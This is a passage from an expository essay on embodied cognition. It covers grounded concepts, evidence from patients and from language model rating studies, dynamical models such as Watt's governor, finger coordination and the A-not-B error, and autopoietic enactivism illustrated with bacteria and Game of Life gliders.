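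Vannuscorps and Caramazza later qualified this conclusion in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*. People born without upper limbs again recognised mimed hand actions normally when they could see them clearly, but they were less accurate than other people when the display was degraded. It seems that having hands helps a person make out a hand action in difficult conditions, but isn't needed to know what the action is.

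These people are the closest real equivalent to Lakoff and Johnson's spherical being, and they pose a problem for conceptualization. A defender could reply that recognising an action by sight is not the same as having a concept of it, so people who recognise actions equally well may still have different concepts of them. A weaker reply is that these people simulate hand actions with their feet. If so, people with different bodies can arrive at much the same understanding, which conceptualization denies.

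Studies of brain damage come closer to testing concepts, though their results conflict. *An investigation of semantic similarity judgments about action and non-action verbs*, a study of people with Parkinson's disease, describes evidence on both sides. In 34 patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys motor neurons, wasting of the motor cortex was associated with poorer understanding of action verbs but not of nouns for objects. However, a study of 27 stroke patients did not find a more specific link between damage to the motor area for a body part and poorer understanding of words for that part's actions.

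*Preserved Tool Knowledge in the Context of Impaired Action Knowledge* (Garcea, Dombovy and Mahon, 2013) describes a 47-year-old man with a large lesion in the left frontal and parietal lobes, which had paralysed his right arm and leg. His knowledge of actions was impaired, but he still knew about tools. If the concept of a hammer consisted largely of simulating how to swing one, he should have lost much of it. One patient can't establish how brains usually work, but a single clear case is enough to show that a person can know about tools without intact knowledge of how to use them. He had decades of experience with a working arm before his injury, so the case leaves open whether he could have acquired the concept without that experience.

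People blind from birth have never seen actions or colours. According to *Brain Signatures of Embodied Semantics and Language*, action verbs activate the same region of the left temporal lobe in blind and sighted people, which suggests that the region stores something other than visual memories of movement. Colour words, however, activate areas towards the back of the brain that handle simple visual features in sighted people, whereas people born blind seem to rely more on temporal areas associated with word meaning. Blind people can think and talk about blue, but their brains may do it differently. Whether their concept of blue is therefore different depends on whether we identify a concept by what it represents (its content) or by how the brain represents it (its vehicle).

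### What can be learned from text

Language models, which are trained on huge quantities of writing, allow another test of how far concepts depend on having a body. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini 1.0 Pro with people. In two large surveys, people had rated words on scales such as how pleasant they are, how strongly one experiences them by smell, and how much one uses the torso in dealing with them. The researchers gave the models the same instructions for about 4,400 words, but reworded the questions about the senses and movement to ask how far "human beings" experience each thing, because the GPT models kept replying that they had no body.

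The models matched people well on some scales and badly on others. GPT-3.5's ratings of pleasantness correlated with the human average at 0.90, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. They found no sign of lower agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons on scales that don't mention a particular sense or body part, such as emotion, size and ease of imagining. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movements of parts of the body.

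GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also learned from images, improved on the text-only models mainly on scales connected with vision. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways too, so training on images may not explain all of the improvement. Xu and colleagues conclude that language alone can supply much of a human concept, but that considerable sensory and motor experience seems essential for the rest.

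Part of this result does not hold for newer models. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 of them, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a different set of ratings for 751 nouns. On the sensory scales, the ratings of several of the larger models correlated with people's at more than 0.8. Qwen3 8B, which handles only text, reached 0.81, so images were not essential. Size made a large difference in some model families. The text-only model Llama 3.1 scored −0.16 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and 0.73 with 70 billion.

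The models remained weak on movement. On the one scale that covered it, scores ranged from −0.06 to 0.69, and larger models were often no better than smaller ones. Xu and colleagues had suggested two explanations for the weakness they found. People may seldom write down which parts of the body they use, leaving little in text for a model to learn from, or motor knowledge may depend more on actually moving. The newer results don't show which explanation is right.

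These tests don't show whether a human concept of a flower contains a re-enacted smell. A model that rates flowers highly for smell has learned that people smell flowers, which someone born without a sense of smell could also learn. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that bodies are unnecessary, because people with bodies wrote the text. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) makes this point by describing language as something that encodes bodily relations and can pass them on. The ratings do show that much of the information Barsalou expects a person to get from seeing and touching is also available from text.

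### Justice

The standard objection to Barsalou's theory is that it has difficulty explaining abstract concepts. It is easy to say what a simulation of a dog would contain, but justice has no look or sound, and no characteristic movement goes with it. Lakoff and Johnson would explain justice through a metaphor, perhaps a pair of scales. Defenders of grounded concepts now more often appeal to whole situations. Thinking about justice might partly re-enact being cheated, getting angry, and feeling relieved when somebody put things right.

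When psychologists ask people to list whatever comes to mind for abstract words, many of the answers draw on bodily, emotional or social experience. Chlapanis and colleagues repeated one of these experiments with 21 models, using 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into sensory and motor properties, emotions and other inner states, social properties, and mere verbal associations, then compared how often each type came up for each word. They estimate that the answers of two separate groups of people would correlate at about 0.97, but no model's correlation with people exceeded 0.38. The leading models gave more verbal associations than people did and mentioned emotions and inner states less often. They mentioned sensory and motor properties about as often as people did, but for different words.

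The same models had done much better at rating words, and the choice of words didn't explain the difference. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, the models reached 78 per cent of the human level when rating but only 32 per cent when listing. Chlapanis and colleagues infer that the models have the information but don't use it as people do when they answer freely.

This is good evidence that feelings come readily to mind when people think about abstract things, but it is less clearly evidence about what the concepts are made of. The distinction between concept and conception is especially important here. When thinking about justice, one person may think of a courtroom and another of a shared cake, yet they can argue about whether a tax is just and understand each other. What they have in common is therefore neither the courtroom nor the cake. A simulation of a courtroom also wouldn't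 by itself distinguish justice from law or punishment.

Barsalou replies that his opponents explain abstract concepts no better than he does. Saying that the brain contains an arbitrary symbol for justice labels the concept without explaining what it is to understand it. He has a point, but it leaves both sides without a good theory of abstract concepts and gives no reason to prefer his.

### Influence or composition

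The experiments support the modest claim that sensory and motor systems influence how people use at least some of their concepts. Mahon and Caramazza can accept this, and Mahon has defended a compromise in which amodal symbols form the core of a concept and simulations add detail, such as what a swan's beak looks like or how a hammer feels in the hand. This compromise fits the evidence from brain damage and from people born without hands better than the strong claim that concepts are made of simulations.

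A mixed version of the strong claim is harder to rule out. On this version, the concept of a dog includes some stored sights and sounds along with much else, so losing any one part leaves most of the concept intact. A patient could then lose the motor part of his concept of a hammer and still pass tests of what hammers are for. To choose between this view and Mahon's compromise, we would need a way to tell which parts of a person's knowledge about hammers belong to the concept, and experiments on reaction times or brain activity don't provide one. The two sides may also be closer than they sound, since Barsalou treats it as an open question whether the brain's higher association areas hold abstractions drawn from sensory and motor experience. Such a representation would be grounded in the sense that it began in seeing and doing, but if it no longer needed the visual or motor cortex, it would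 now be close to amodal.

Even if the strong claim were true, concepts would still be inside the head, because Barsalou's simulations take place in the brain's sensory and motor systems. But the simulations are a problem for the idea that a mind could have become what it is without a body, because a brain that had never seen or handled anything would have nothing to re-enact.

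## Dynamical systems: cognition as continuous change

Barsalou changes what representations are made of but keeps them. Dynamicists, who treat thinking and acting as the behaviour of dynamical systems, take up the idea that Shapiro calls replacement. They explain behaviour without step-by-step rules for handling symbols. Instead, they use mathematics that physicists developed for planets and pendulums, which describes how several quantities change continuously and affect one another.

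Dynamicists' main complaint about symbolic models concerns time. A Turing machine's table lists which state follows which, but not how long each step takes, so a machine that takes a second per step and one that takes a year carry out the same computation. *The place of time in cognition* (2020) sets out the dynamicists' argument that symbolic models therefore omit the obvious fact that thinking happens in real time, and that modellers have to add separate assumptions about timing. Computationalists commonly assume that every step takes some fixed time, so that a task with more steps should take longer. But somebody catching a ball needs to have their hand in the right place at the right moment, and dynamicists think a theory should explain this kind of timing from the start.

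### States, attractors and coupling

*Dynamical Systems Hypothesis in Cognitive Science*, an encyclopedia entry by Robert Port, defines a dynamical system as a set of quantities that change together over time according to some equations. The modeller must choose enough quantities to determine what happens next. For a swinging forearm, the angle alone is not enough, because an arm at 60 degrees could be moving up or down. Angle and velocity together may be enough. Every state of the arm is then a point on a plane, with angle along one axis and velocity along the other. This plane is the arm's state space, and the path the point follows as the arm moves is a trajectory.

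Port treats the arm as a heavily damped spring. Wherever the arm starts, it settles at the spring's resting angle, which makes that angle an attractor. If the nervous system can set the resting angle to match a target, the arm will reach the target from any direction and distance without a planned path. The model also explains why longer movements reach higher top speeds, and why an arm knocked off course still reaches its target. In Shadmehr and Wise's model, by contrast, the brain keeps calculating how far the hand still has to go. The spring model spares the brain much of that work, but something must still choose the target and set the resting angle.

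Coupling is easiest to see with two quantities. Suppose that two people are talking at once and each gets louder to be heard over the other. Let x and y be the loudness of their voices:

dx/dt = 2 − x + cy

dy/dt = 2 − y + cx

Here dx/dt is the rate at which x changes, and c measures how strongly each speaker responds to the other. If c is 0, they ignore each other and both settle at a loudness of 2, since x falls whenever it is above 2 and rises whenever it is below. If c is ½ and both start at 2, each rate of change is 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, so both get louder. They settle at 4, where 2 − 4 + 2 = 0.

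The number c is a control parameter, a quantity that shapes how the system changes but that the equations hold fixed. As c increases, the attractor moves upwards, and when c reaches 1 it disappears. According to the equations, the two people then get louder for ever. Real voices can only get so loud, so a better model would include a limit. Mathematicians call the attractor's disappearance a bifurcation, a change in which attractors appear, vanish or lose their stability as a parameter passes a critical value.

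The speakers are coupled because each one's equation contains the other's loudness. If a recording that plays at a loudness of 2 replaces the second speaker, and c is still ½, the first speaker settles at 3 instead of 4. The recording affects her but she doesn't affect it, so the two are not coupled. Nobody could discover the level of 4 by studying only her responses to recordings. Dynamicists think that brains, bodies and surroundings are often coupled as the two speakers are. This coupling doesn't settle whether the surroundings are part of the mind, since the two speakers are coupled and neither is part of the other.

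### Watt's governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made these ideas famous in 1995 with an example from the steam age. Factory owners in the eighteenth century needed an engine's flywheel to turn at a constant speed, even though the steam pressure and the load on the engine kept changing. Somebody could control the speed by adjusting the valve that lets in the steam. Van Gelder asked how a machine might do it, and first imagined a governor that works by computing:

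1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed, and go back to step 1 if they match.
3. Otherwise, measure the steam pressure.
4. Calculate how much the pressure needs to change.
5. Calculate how far to move the valve.
6. Move the valve, then go back to step 1.

This device contains states that stand for speeds and pressures, and it applies rules to them in sequence. It also divides the job among parts that pass messages to one another. Van Gelder thought these features normally occur together.

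James Watt's governor works differently. A vertical spindle turns with the flywheel, and two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends hang from the spindle. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the valve. Less steam gets in, so the engine slows. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens. With θ as the angle of the arms from the vertical, van Gelder gave this equation for their motion:

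d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

The left-hand side is the acceleration of the arm angle. On the right, ω is the speed of the engine and n depends on the gearing, so nω is the speed of the spindle. The first term describes how the spinning throws the arms outwards. The second describes how gravity (g) pulls arms of length l back down, and the third describes how friction at the hinges (r) slows them. Without friction, they would keep swinging up and down.

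The arms come to rest where the first two terms cancel out, which happens when cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). For arms 40 centimetres long on a spindle that turns at 7 radians (just over one turn) a second, the cosine is 0.5 and the angle is 60 degrees. At 8 radians a second the angle is about 67 degrees, so the arms have a different attractor at each engine speed.

This calculation treats the engine speed as a control parameter. In a working governor the arms move the valve, which changes the speed, so a full description needs a second equation in which the change in ω depends on the valve and therefore on θ. Because the arms and the engine are coupled, the attractor shifts as the arms move towards it.

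Van Gelder concluded that Watt's governor neither computes nor represents. It doesn't compute, he argued, because the engine, arms and valve all change at once rather than in steps, and any way of dividing the process into separate operations would be arbitrary. He gave several reasons for denying that the arm angle represents the engine's speed. Engineers explain the governor without mentioning representations. The angle matches the speed only once the arms have settled. The angle and the speed also continually determine each other, and van Gelder considered this relationship too subtle to describe as one thing standing for another. He suggested that people may be more like Watt's governor than like a Turing machine.

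### Does the arm angle stand for the speed?

Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, argues that the governor does contain representations. For Bechtel, a representation involves what is represented, a state that carries information about it, and a user that relies on that state to deal with what is represented. In the governor these are the flywheel's speed, the arm angle and the valve. They work on separate physical principles, with steam pressure driving the flywheel, rotation lifting the arms and a mechanical linkage moving the valve. To understand why it helps to close the valve when the arms rise, one has to know that raised arms mean a fast engine. Bechtel thinks it doesn't matter whether engineers use the word "representation" when they explain this.

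Van Gelder's point about the arms lagging behind the engine may even help Bechtel. A representation must be capable of error, and while the arms lag, their angle briefly misrepresents the engine's speed. Bechtel holds that a state represents something if its function is to carry information about it, even when it fails to do so. The arms have this function because Watt put them there to control the valve according to the engine's speed. If a ball fell off one of them, the angle would misrepresent the speed, as a faulty speedometer does.

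A drawback of Bechtel's definition is that it makes representations very common. The height of the float in a toilet cistern would count as one, because it carries information about the water level and the inlet valve uses that information. Bechtel concedes that the governor is not a particularly interesting case. He separates the question of whether a state stands in for something from the question of what format it has, and thinks dynamicists are wrong about the first but have new ideas about the second.

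Van Gelder and Bechtel may also mean different things by "representation", although their definitions are close. Van Gelder requires a state to stand in for something "by virtue of some general representational scheme". A map has such a scheme, since the mapmaker could use it to show other towns and rivers. The arm angle is a single quantity with a single use, and whether its relation to speed counts as a general scheme depends on how strictly one reads the phrase.

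Some dynamicists have made concessions about the governor but kept their other claims. The philosopher Anthony Chemero replied to Bechtel that one may call the arm angle a representation, but that doing so adds nothing once we can use the equations to predict how the governor will behave. This is true for prediction but less clearly true for design, because an engineer replacing the arms would look for something else that varies with the engine's speed.

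*Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a blog post by a psychologist in Gibson's tradition, allows that Bechtel may be right about the governor but argues that patterns in light and sound also meet his definition of a representation. These patterns carry information about objects and events, and animals use them to guide their movements. If they are representations, they are outside the animal. The post leaves open what to call the brain activity that the patterns cause, and the psychologist admits in the comments to being unsure about this. But the argument shows that Bechtel's definition alone doesn't place representations in the head.

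Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, objects mainly to how van Gelder uses the governor. Van Gelder wanted it to do for dynamicists what the Turing machine does for computationalists. But a Turing machine is a mathematical object, and mathematicians have proved which other machines are equivalent to it. The governor is a physical device, and no theorem picks out the systems that are relevantly similar to it, so the claim that people are among them has no exact meaning. The governor is also not a building block for models of the mind in the way that a simulated neuron is for neural networks. Eliasmith concludes that it can only be an analogy, and that its lessons were already familiar by 1995, since neural networks had shown that a system could perform cognitive tasks without rules for symbols.

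The governor is still useful as an analogy because it shows that a task described as measuring, comparing and adjusting can be done by a device that doesn't perform these as separate steps, contrary to what many people had assumed. It shows much less about tasks that involve past events or absent things. In its usual form, the governor returns to one attractor after every disturbance and keeps no record of what disturbed it. A creature that remembers where it left its food needs more than this, and dynamicists such as Randall Beer have gone on to study simulated agents that learn.

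### Two fingers

The best-tested dynamical model of human behaviour describes how people wag both index fingers from side to side. At a slow pace, two patterns are easy. In the mirror pattern, the fingers move inwards together and then outwards together. In the parallel pattern, they both go left and then both go right, like windscreen wipers. Scott Kelso reported in the early 1980s that when people start with the parallel pattern and gradually speed up, their fingers at some point slip into the mirror pattern. If they then slow down again, they tend to stay in the mirror pattern, and speeding up doesn't make anyone switch from mirror to parallel.

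In 1985 Hermann Haken, Kelso and Herbert Bunz described all this with a single variable, the relative phase φ, which measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. In the mirror pattern φ is 0 degrees, and the fingers are in phase. In the parallel pattern it is 180 degrees, and they are in anti-phase. The model is a landscape with a height V for each value of φ:

V(φ) = −a cos φ − b cos 2φ

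The relative phase moves downhill, at a speed equal to the steepness of the slope. This gives the equation of motion:

dφ/dt = −dV/dφ = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Both a and b are positive, and the ratio b/a falls as the fingers move faster. Both sines are zero at 0 and at 180 degrees, so the fingers could in principle stay in either pattern. Whether they do depends on how they respond to a small disturbance.

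Suppose that something pushes φ slightly away from 180 degrees, by an amount δ. For small δ in radians, sin φ is then about −δ and sin 2φ is about 2δ. Putting these into the equation gives

dδ/dt ≈ (a − 4b)δ

If a − 4b is negative, meaning b/a is greater than 1/4, the disturbance shrinks and the fingers return to anti-phase. Below that value the disturbance grows. The same calculation for the in-phase pattern gives −(a + 4b)δ, which is always negative for positive δ, so that pattern is stable at every speed.

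With a = 1, the two cases look like this:

| | Slow: b = 1 | Fast: b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the landscape at in-phase | −2 | −1.2 |
| Height of the landscape at anti-phase | 0 | 0.8 |
| Rate of change of a small disturbance to anti-phase | −3δ | +0.2δ |

At the slow speed, anti-phase is a shallow valley, separated by a ridge about 1.1 high from the deeper valley at in-phase. If a disturbance moves φ to 170 degrees, the equation gives a rate of about +0.51, and φ returns towards 180. At the fast speed, the ridge has gone and anti-phase is the top of a hill. The same disturbance now gives a rate of about −0.04, so φ drifts away from 180 and settles at 0. When the fingers slow down again, the valley at anti-phase reappears, but φ stays at the bottom of the in-phase valley.

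Haken, Kelso and Bunz built the equation to reproduce the switch, so reproducing it is weak evidence for the equation. But the equation also has consequences they did not build in. As b/a falls towards 1/4, the anti-phase valley gets flatter, and disturbances take longer to die away. A disturbance shrinks to about a third of its size in a time of 1/(4b − a). With a = 1, that is a third of a unit when b = 1, one unit when b = 0.5, and five units when b = 0.3. So people close to the switching point should recover more slowly from a push. And since muscles and nerves are always a little noisy, the relative phase should also vary more just before the switch.

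Kelso, John Scholz and Gregor Schöner found both effects in the following two years. As a metronome sped up, people's relative phase became much more variable before they switched out of the anti-phase pattern, but showed no such increase in the in-phase pattern. When the researchers briefly pushed one finger, people in anti-phase took longer to recover the closer they were to the switching speed. The theory that the brain simply switches to an easier programme at a certain speed doesn't predict these effects without extra assumptions. Any model in which an attractor gradually weakens and disappears would predict them, so the results are better evidence that the anti-phase pattern gradually loses stability than that this particular equation is correct.

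Haken, Kelso and Bunz's equation has no terms for muscles or neurons, and it seems to apply to more than one kind of connection. In 1990 Richard Schmidt, Claudia Carello and Michael Turvey asked pairs of seated people to swing their lower legs in time while watching each other. Pairs who swung in anti-phase also switched to in-phase as the pace increased, although they were linked only by sight. In 2001 Franz Mechsner and colleagues asked people to wag their fingers with one palm up and the other down, so that a mirror-image movement required different muscles on the two sides. People still slipped into the movement that looked symmetrical. This suggests that the instability lies at least partly in the relation between perceived movements, which is consistent with the equation but not predicted by it.

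Dynamicists consider this independence from any particular mechanism a strength, as in Newton's laws. Zednik (2011), in *Dynamical Explanation*, notes that philosophers usually contrast such laws with the mechanisms that other cognitive scientists look for. Some philosophers doubt that a law without a mechanism explains anything. Another worry is that finger wagging is barely cognitive. Esther Thelen and her colleagues chose an example that psychologists had long regarded as a test of what infants know.

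### The A-not-B error

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that infants of about eight to twelve months make a strange mistake. An adult repeatedly hides a toy at one place, A, and each time the infant reaches for it and finds it. Then, while the infant watches, the adult hides the toy at a second place, B. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A.

Piaget took this as evidence about the infant's concept of an object. Adults think of a toy as something that exists independently and stays where somebody put it. On Piaget's reading, the infant hasn't yet separated the toy from the action that previously produced it, and so repeats the action. By about twelve months infants stop making the mistake in the standard task, which Piaget explained by the maturing of their concept of an object.

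In 2001 Thelen, Schöner, Christian Scheier and Linda Smith proposed an explanation that doesn't mention a concept of objects. Imagine a line on which each point x is a direction in which the infant could reach. Each point has an activation u, which changes over time, and the infant reaches in the direction where activation is highest. Leaving out random noise, the equation has this general form:

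τ ∂u(x,t)/∂t = −u(x,t) + h + S(x,t) + ∫ w(x − x′) f(u(x′,t)) dx′

The constant τ sets how slowly activation changes, and h is the level it returns to without input. The input S comes from three sources: the two hiding places in front of the infant, the adult hiding the toy, and a memory of earlier reaches. The last term describes how points on the line affect one another. The function f lets a point influence others only if its activation is high enough, and w makes that point excite its neighbours and inhibit points further away.

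A simplified case shows where the error comes from. Leave out the interaction between points, and suppose that earlier reaches give A an advantage of 2 units while the hiding of the toy adds 6 units at B. If the adult takes long enough over the hiding, B's lead over A approaches 4. Afterwards the extra input to B stops but the memory of reaching to A remains, so after a time t, B's lead is

6e^(−t/τ) − 2

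This falls to zero when t is about 1.1τ. An infant who can reach straight away goes to B, and one who has to wait longer goes to A. The numbers are only illustrative. The pattern fits what Adele Diamond had found by testing infants repeatedly as they grew. At seven and a half months, a delay of under two seconds was enough to produce the error, and by twelve months it took more than ten seconds.

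Thelen and her colleagues explained this development by raising the resting level, h. Hiding the toy at B then increases activation there enough for the points around B to keep one another active after the input stops, so the older infant can keep to a decision to reach to B during the delay. The equation has no term for a belief that objects continue to exist, although a peak of activation that lasts after the toy is hidden looks a lot like a memory of where to reach.

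If the error comes from the memory of a reach, it shouldn't need a hidden toy. Smith, Thelen and colleagues reported in 1999 that infants made the same error with no toy, when the adult waved a lid at A several times and then waved one at B. Infants were much more likely to reach correctly if they sat for the reaches to A and stood, with an adult's support, for the reach to B. In other experiments, putting small weights on infants' wrists for only the A trials or only the B trials also reduced the error. The researchers proposed that the memory of reaching to A included how the body felt, so it had less influence on a reach that would feel different.

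These results are hard to explain if the error comes only from an immature concept of objects, because standing up doesn't teach an infant anything about toys. The experiment without a toy is especially hard for Piaget's account to explain, since there is no hidden object to misunderstand. The evidence from posture and weight supports the field equation less directly. The equation has a variable for possible reaches but none for posture or weight, so the modeller has to assume that changing them weakens the memory input. Someone who attributes the error to difficulty suppressing a habit could equally say that a change of posture interrupts the habit.

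Other researchers have argued that the error depends on what infants think the adult is telling them. József Topál, György Gergely and colleagues (2008) tested ten-month-olds in three conditions. The adult either looked at the infant, spoke and smiled while hiding the toy, as adults normally do in this task, hid it without these signals, or stayed out of sight. The error rate was 81 per cent when the adult gave the signals and 41 per cent when a visible adult did not. Topál and colleagues proposed that infants in the usual version treat the hiding as a lesson and learn that this kind of toy belongs at A. John Spencer, Evelina Dineva and Smith replied that an adult's looks and words also draw attention to a hiding place. They argued that infants who pay less attention to A form a weaker memory of it, so a dynamic field model can produce fewer errors without assuming that infants learn a lesson.

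The reply is reasonable, but almost anything that affects an infant's reach can go into the field equation as a stronger or weaker input. Researchers therefore need to measure those inputs independently before they can use the model to rule out many rivals. Studies that measure looking instead of reaching raise a further problem. Ayesha Ahmed and Ted Ruffman found in 1998 that infants who reached to A looked longer when an adult retrieved the toy from A than from B, as if they had expected it at B. Thelen's group regarded looking and reaching as different tasks with different dynamics. Even so, if infants can show that they know where the toy is while reaching for the wrong place, a theory that explains their reaching does not yet explain what they know.

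### Van Gelder's hypothesis

In 1998 van Gelder stated the general claim that examples like these are supposed to support. He divided it into two hypotheses, one about what cognitive agents are and one about how to understand them.

The nature hypothesis is that every kind of cognitive performance by a natural agent, such as a person or an animal, is the behaviour of a dynamical system formed by some set of the agent's changing quantities. Van Gelder adds that this must be true at the highest level of causal organisation relevant to explaining the performance. The knowledge hypothesis is that scientists can and should understand cognition by building dynamical models, using the mathematics of dynamical systems, and thinking about the mind in dynamical terms, for instance by asking when something happens as well as what happens next.

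The nature hypothesis would be trivial without the phrase about levels. The voltages in a laptop's circuits form a dynamical system, but we explain how the laptop calculates taxes by describing its symbols and program. Van Gelder claims that people, unlike laptops, will be best explained in terms of changing quantities even at the level of decisions and actions.

Van Gelder also needed a definition of "dynamical system" that excludes ordinary computers. He proposed that a system is dynamical if there are measurable distances between its states and its behaviour depends on those distances. In the finger model, 170 degrees is close to 180, and this closeness affects what the fingers do next. A Turing machine's response to a 7 need not be any more like its response to an 8 than its response to a 1. In the fullest cases, a dynamical system's behaviour also depends on amounts of time, so we can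 describe its rates of change. Critics pointed out that one can define distances for a Turing machine too, by counting the steps between its states. Van Gelder answered that we must be able to specify the distances before we know how the system behaves.

The hypothesis is more moderate than the comparison with Watt's governor suggested, because it doesn't reject representation. Van Gelder reports that most dynamical models include representations of some kind, such as attractors or trajectories, and that only a small but influential group of dynamicists wants to do without them. Eliasmith had already objected to admitting representations in this way. In 1995 van Gelder had described representation and computation as parts of a cluster that normally occur together, and if attractors can count as representations, it is hard to see why the angle of the governor's arms can't.

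The hypothesis also allows for computation in some senses. Eliasmith complained that van Gelder used the word only for symbol manipulation, although people who build neural networks also say their networks compute. In one of van Gelder's own examples, Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend model a decision as preferences that grow and shrink over time until one crosses a threshold, and they too describe this process as a computation, carried out by the nervous system. By 1998 van Gelder accepted that dynamical systems can compute, and claimed only that people are not digital computers.

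Van Gelder presented all this as an empirical hypothesis, which will have failed if cognitive scientists eventually abandon dynamical models for others. He allowed that mental arithmetic might be an exception, though seeming to see numerals in the mind's eye doesn't prove that the brain contains any. Finger movements and reaching suit his approach because much of what needs explaining is their timing and continuous movement. Planning a holiday or following a proof suits it less well. He conceded that the case for a dynamical treatment of many kinds of thinking, taken on their own, was weak, but replied that computational models had not done well with them either.

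Van Gelder asked only how cognitive agents work, and took it for granted that we can recognise them. He did not try to explain what makes a system cognitive. Being a dynamical system is not enough, since one of his standard examples was the solar system, which nobody believes can think.

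## Autopoietic enactivism: cognition as an activity of living things

Autopoietic enactivists hold that cognition grows out of the way living things produce and maintain themselves, and that even a bacterium has the beginnings of it. Philosophers call this the continuity of life and mind. Its best-known defenders are Varela, Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo, whose favourite example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar.

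The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. If the sugar around it is getting more concentrated, it swims for longer before tumbling. Its runs towards the sugar therefore last longer than its runs away, and it gradually gets closer. A chemist can trace this behaviour from the receptors on the bacterium's surface to the motors that turn its tails. Enactivists accept this account but think it leaves out why sugar is good for the bacterium.

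### Self-production and closure

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that living things are autopoietic, from the Greek for "self" and "making". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the components that keep the network going, including a boundary between itself and its surroundings. A bacterium, for example, breaks down sugar and uses the energy and materials to build new membrane and other parts. The membrane holds the reacting molecules together. A crystal growing in a solution also keeps its shape, but it doesn't remake the processes that formed it.

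Varela later generalised the idea to systems such as the nervous system, which don't build themselves out of raw materials. He called this property operational closure. To test for it, Di Paolo and Thompson, in *The Enactive Approach*, draw an arrow from one process to another whenever stopping the first would stop the second. A set of processes is operationally closed if each has an arrow coming in from another member of the set and an arrow going out to another member. In the bacterium, arrows run from metabolism to the membrane and back. An operationally closed system can still depend on its surroundings, as the bacterium does for sugar.

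Di Paolo and Thompson add that the processes must be precarious, which means that each would stop without the network. A bacterium's membrane is precarious because it ordinarily falls apart without the cell's metabolism. If a laboratory supplied everything the membrane needed for repair, it would survive without that metabolism and would no longer be precarious. Di Paolo and Thompson call a system autonomous if it is both operationally closed and precarious. Such a system must keep working to exist, which is why they think it has something at stake.

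### A glider in the Game of Life

Closure is hard to check in a real cell because thousands of chemicals interact there. Randall Beer has therefore studied it in the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970. The game takes place on a grid of squares that are either on or off. At each step, a square that is off turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on. A square that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off.

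A glider is a pattern of five on-squares: a row of three, one directly above the right-hand end of the row, and one diagonally up and to the left of that. At each step, two of the five turn off and two other squares turn on. After four steps, the original shape returns one square down and one to the right. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer also counts the seventeen off-squares that touch the five as part of the glider. The arrangement of all 22 squares produces the next arrangement, including its boundary, so the glider in effect keeps making itself.

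Maturana and Varela used the term "cognitive domain" for the interactions a system can undergo without disintegrating. Beer mapped this domain for the glider in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014) by separating the surroundings that destroy it from those it survives and working out how it reacts to each of the latter. If the glider is in the position just described and a stray on-square is two squares directly above its top on-square, the stray turns off and the glider takes the same form as it would have in empty space. If the stray is instead one row above the top on-square and two columns to its right, it causes an extra square to turn on beside the glider's own, and at the next step there is no glider. Some other surroundings don't destroy the glider but push it into a different one of its sixteen possible forms.

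The cognitive domain therefore depends on how the glider is built as well as on what surrounds it. For example, an empty grid and a grid with a harmless stray square have the same effect on the glider. The glider also changes its surroundings, which then affect it. In *Bittorio revisited*, Beer (2019) worked out every "life" that these mutual effects allow a glider to have on small enough grids.

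Most of these lives are short in crowded surroundings. If each square starts on with probability p, the chance of finding a glider at a given place is 16p⁵(1 − p)¹⁷, because a glider has sixteen forms, each with five squares on and seventeen off. This chance is greatest when p is 5/22, and even then a grid of 10,000 squares contains only about one glider. Beer found that the surroundings destroy almost all of these chance gliders at the next step.

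The model makes the definitions exact but also shows how little they require. A two-by-two block of on-squares never changes, yet each square stays on only because the other three are on, so the block seems to count as closed and precarious. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, argue that autopoiesis requires intrinsic instability and can occur only where components transform one another as molecules do. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, in effect reply by dividing precariousness into three kinds of fragility: in the system as a whole, in its processes and in its thermodynamics. They use the glider to illustrate all three.

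### Why Di Paolo added adaptivity

A glider either exists or doesn't. It can't be ill, and it doesn't steer away from danger. In 2005 Di Paolo argued that autopoiesis alone leaves a bacterium in much the same position. If staying alive is the only standard, all conditions in which the bacterium is alive are equally good, and nothing explains why more sugar is better than less.

Suppose a bacterium has an energy reserve of 100 units and uses 5 a minute. In one place it takes in 3 units a minute, so its reserve falls by 2 a minute and will last 50 minutes. In another it takes in 6, so its reserve grows. At the start, it is equally alive in both places. An adaptive bacterium registers that it is heading towards the limit of what it can survive and changes its behaviour to move away from it. Di Paolo called this ability adaptivity. It requires the bacterium to respond to trends and provides a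 scale of better and worse, on which the bacterium can be hungry or stressed without being dead.

The limit in this example is stipulated, as it usually is in models of survival. But if the bacterium's norms are supposed to be its own, the limit should follow from the way it maintains itself. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, show how to derive such a limit from closure for a glider, but nobody has done the same for a bacterium.

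### Bringing forth a world

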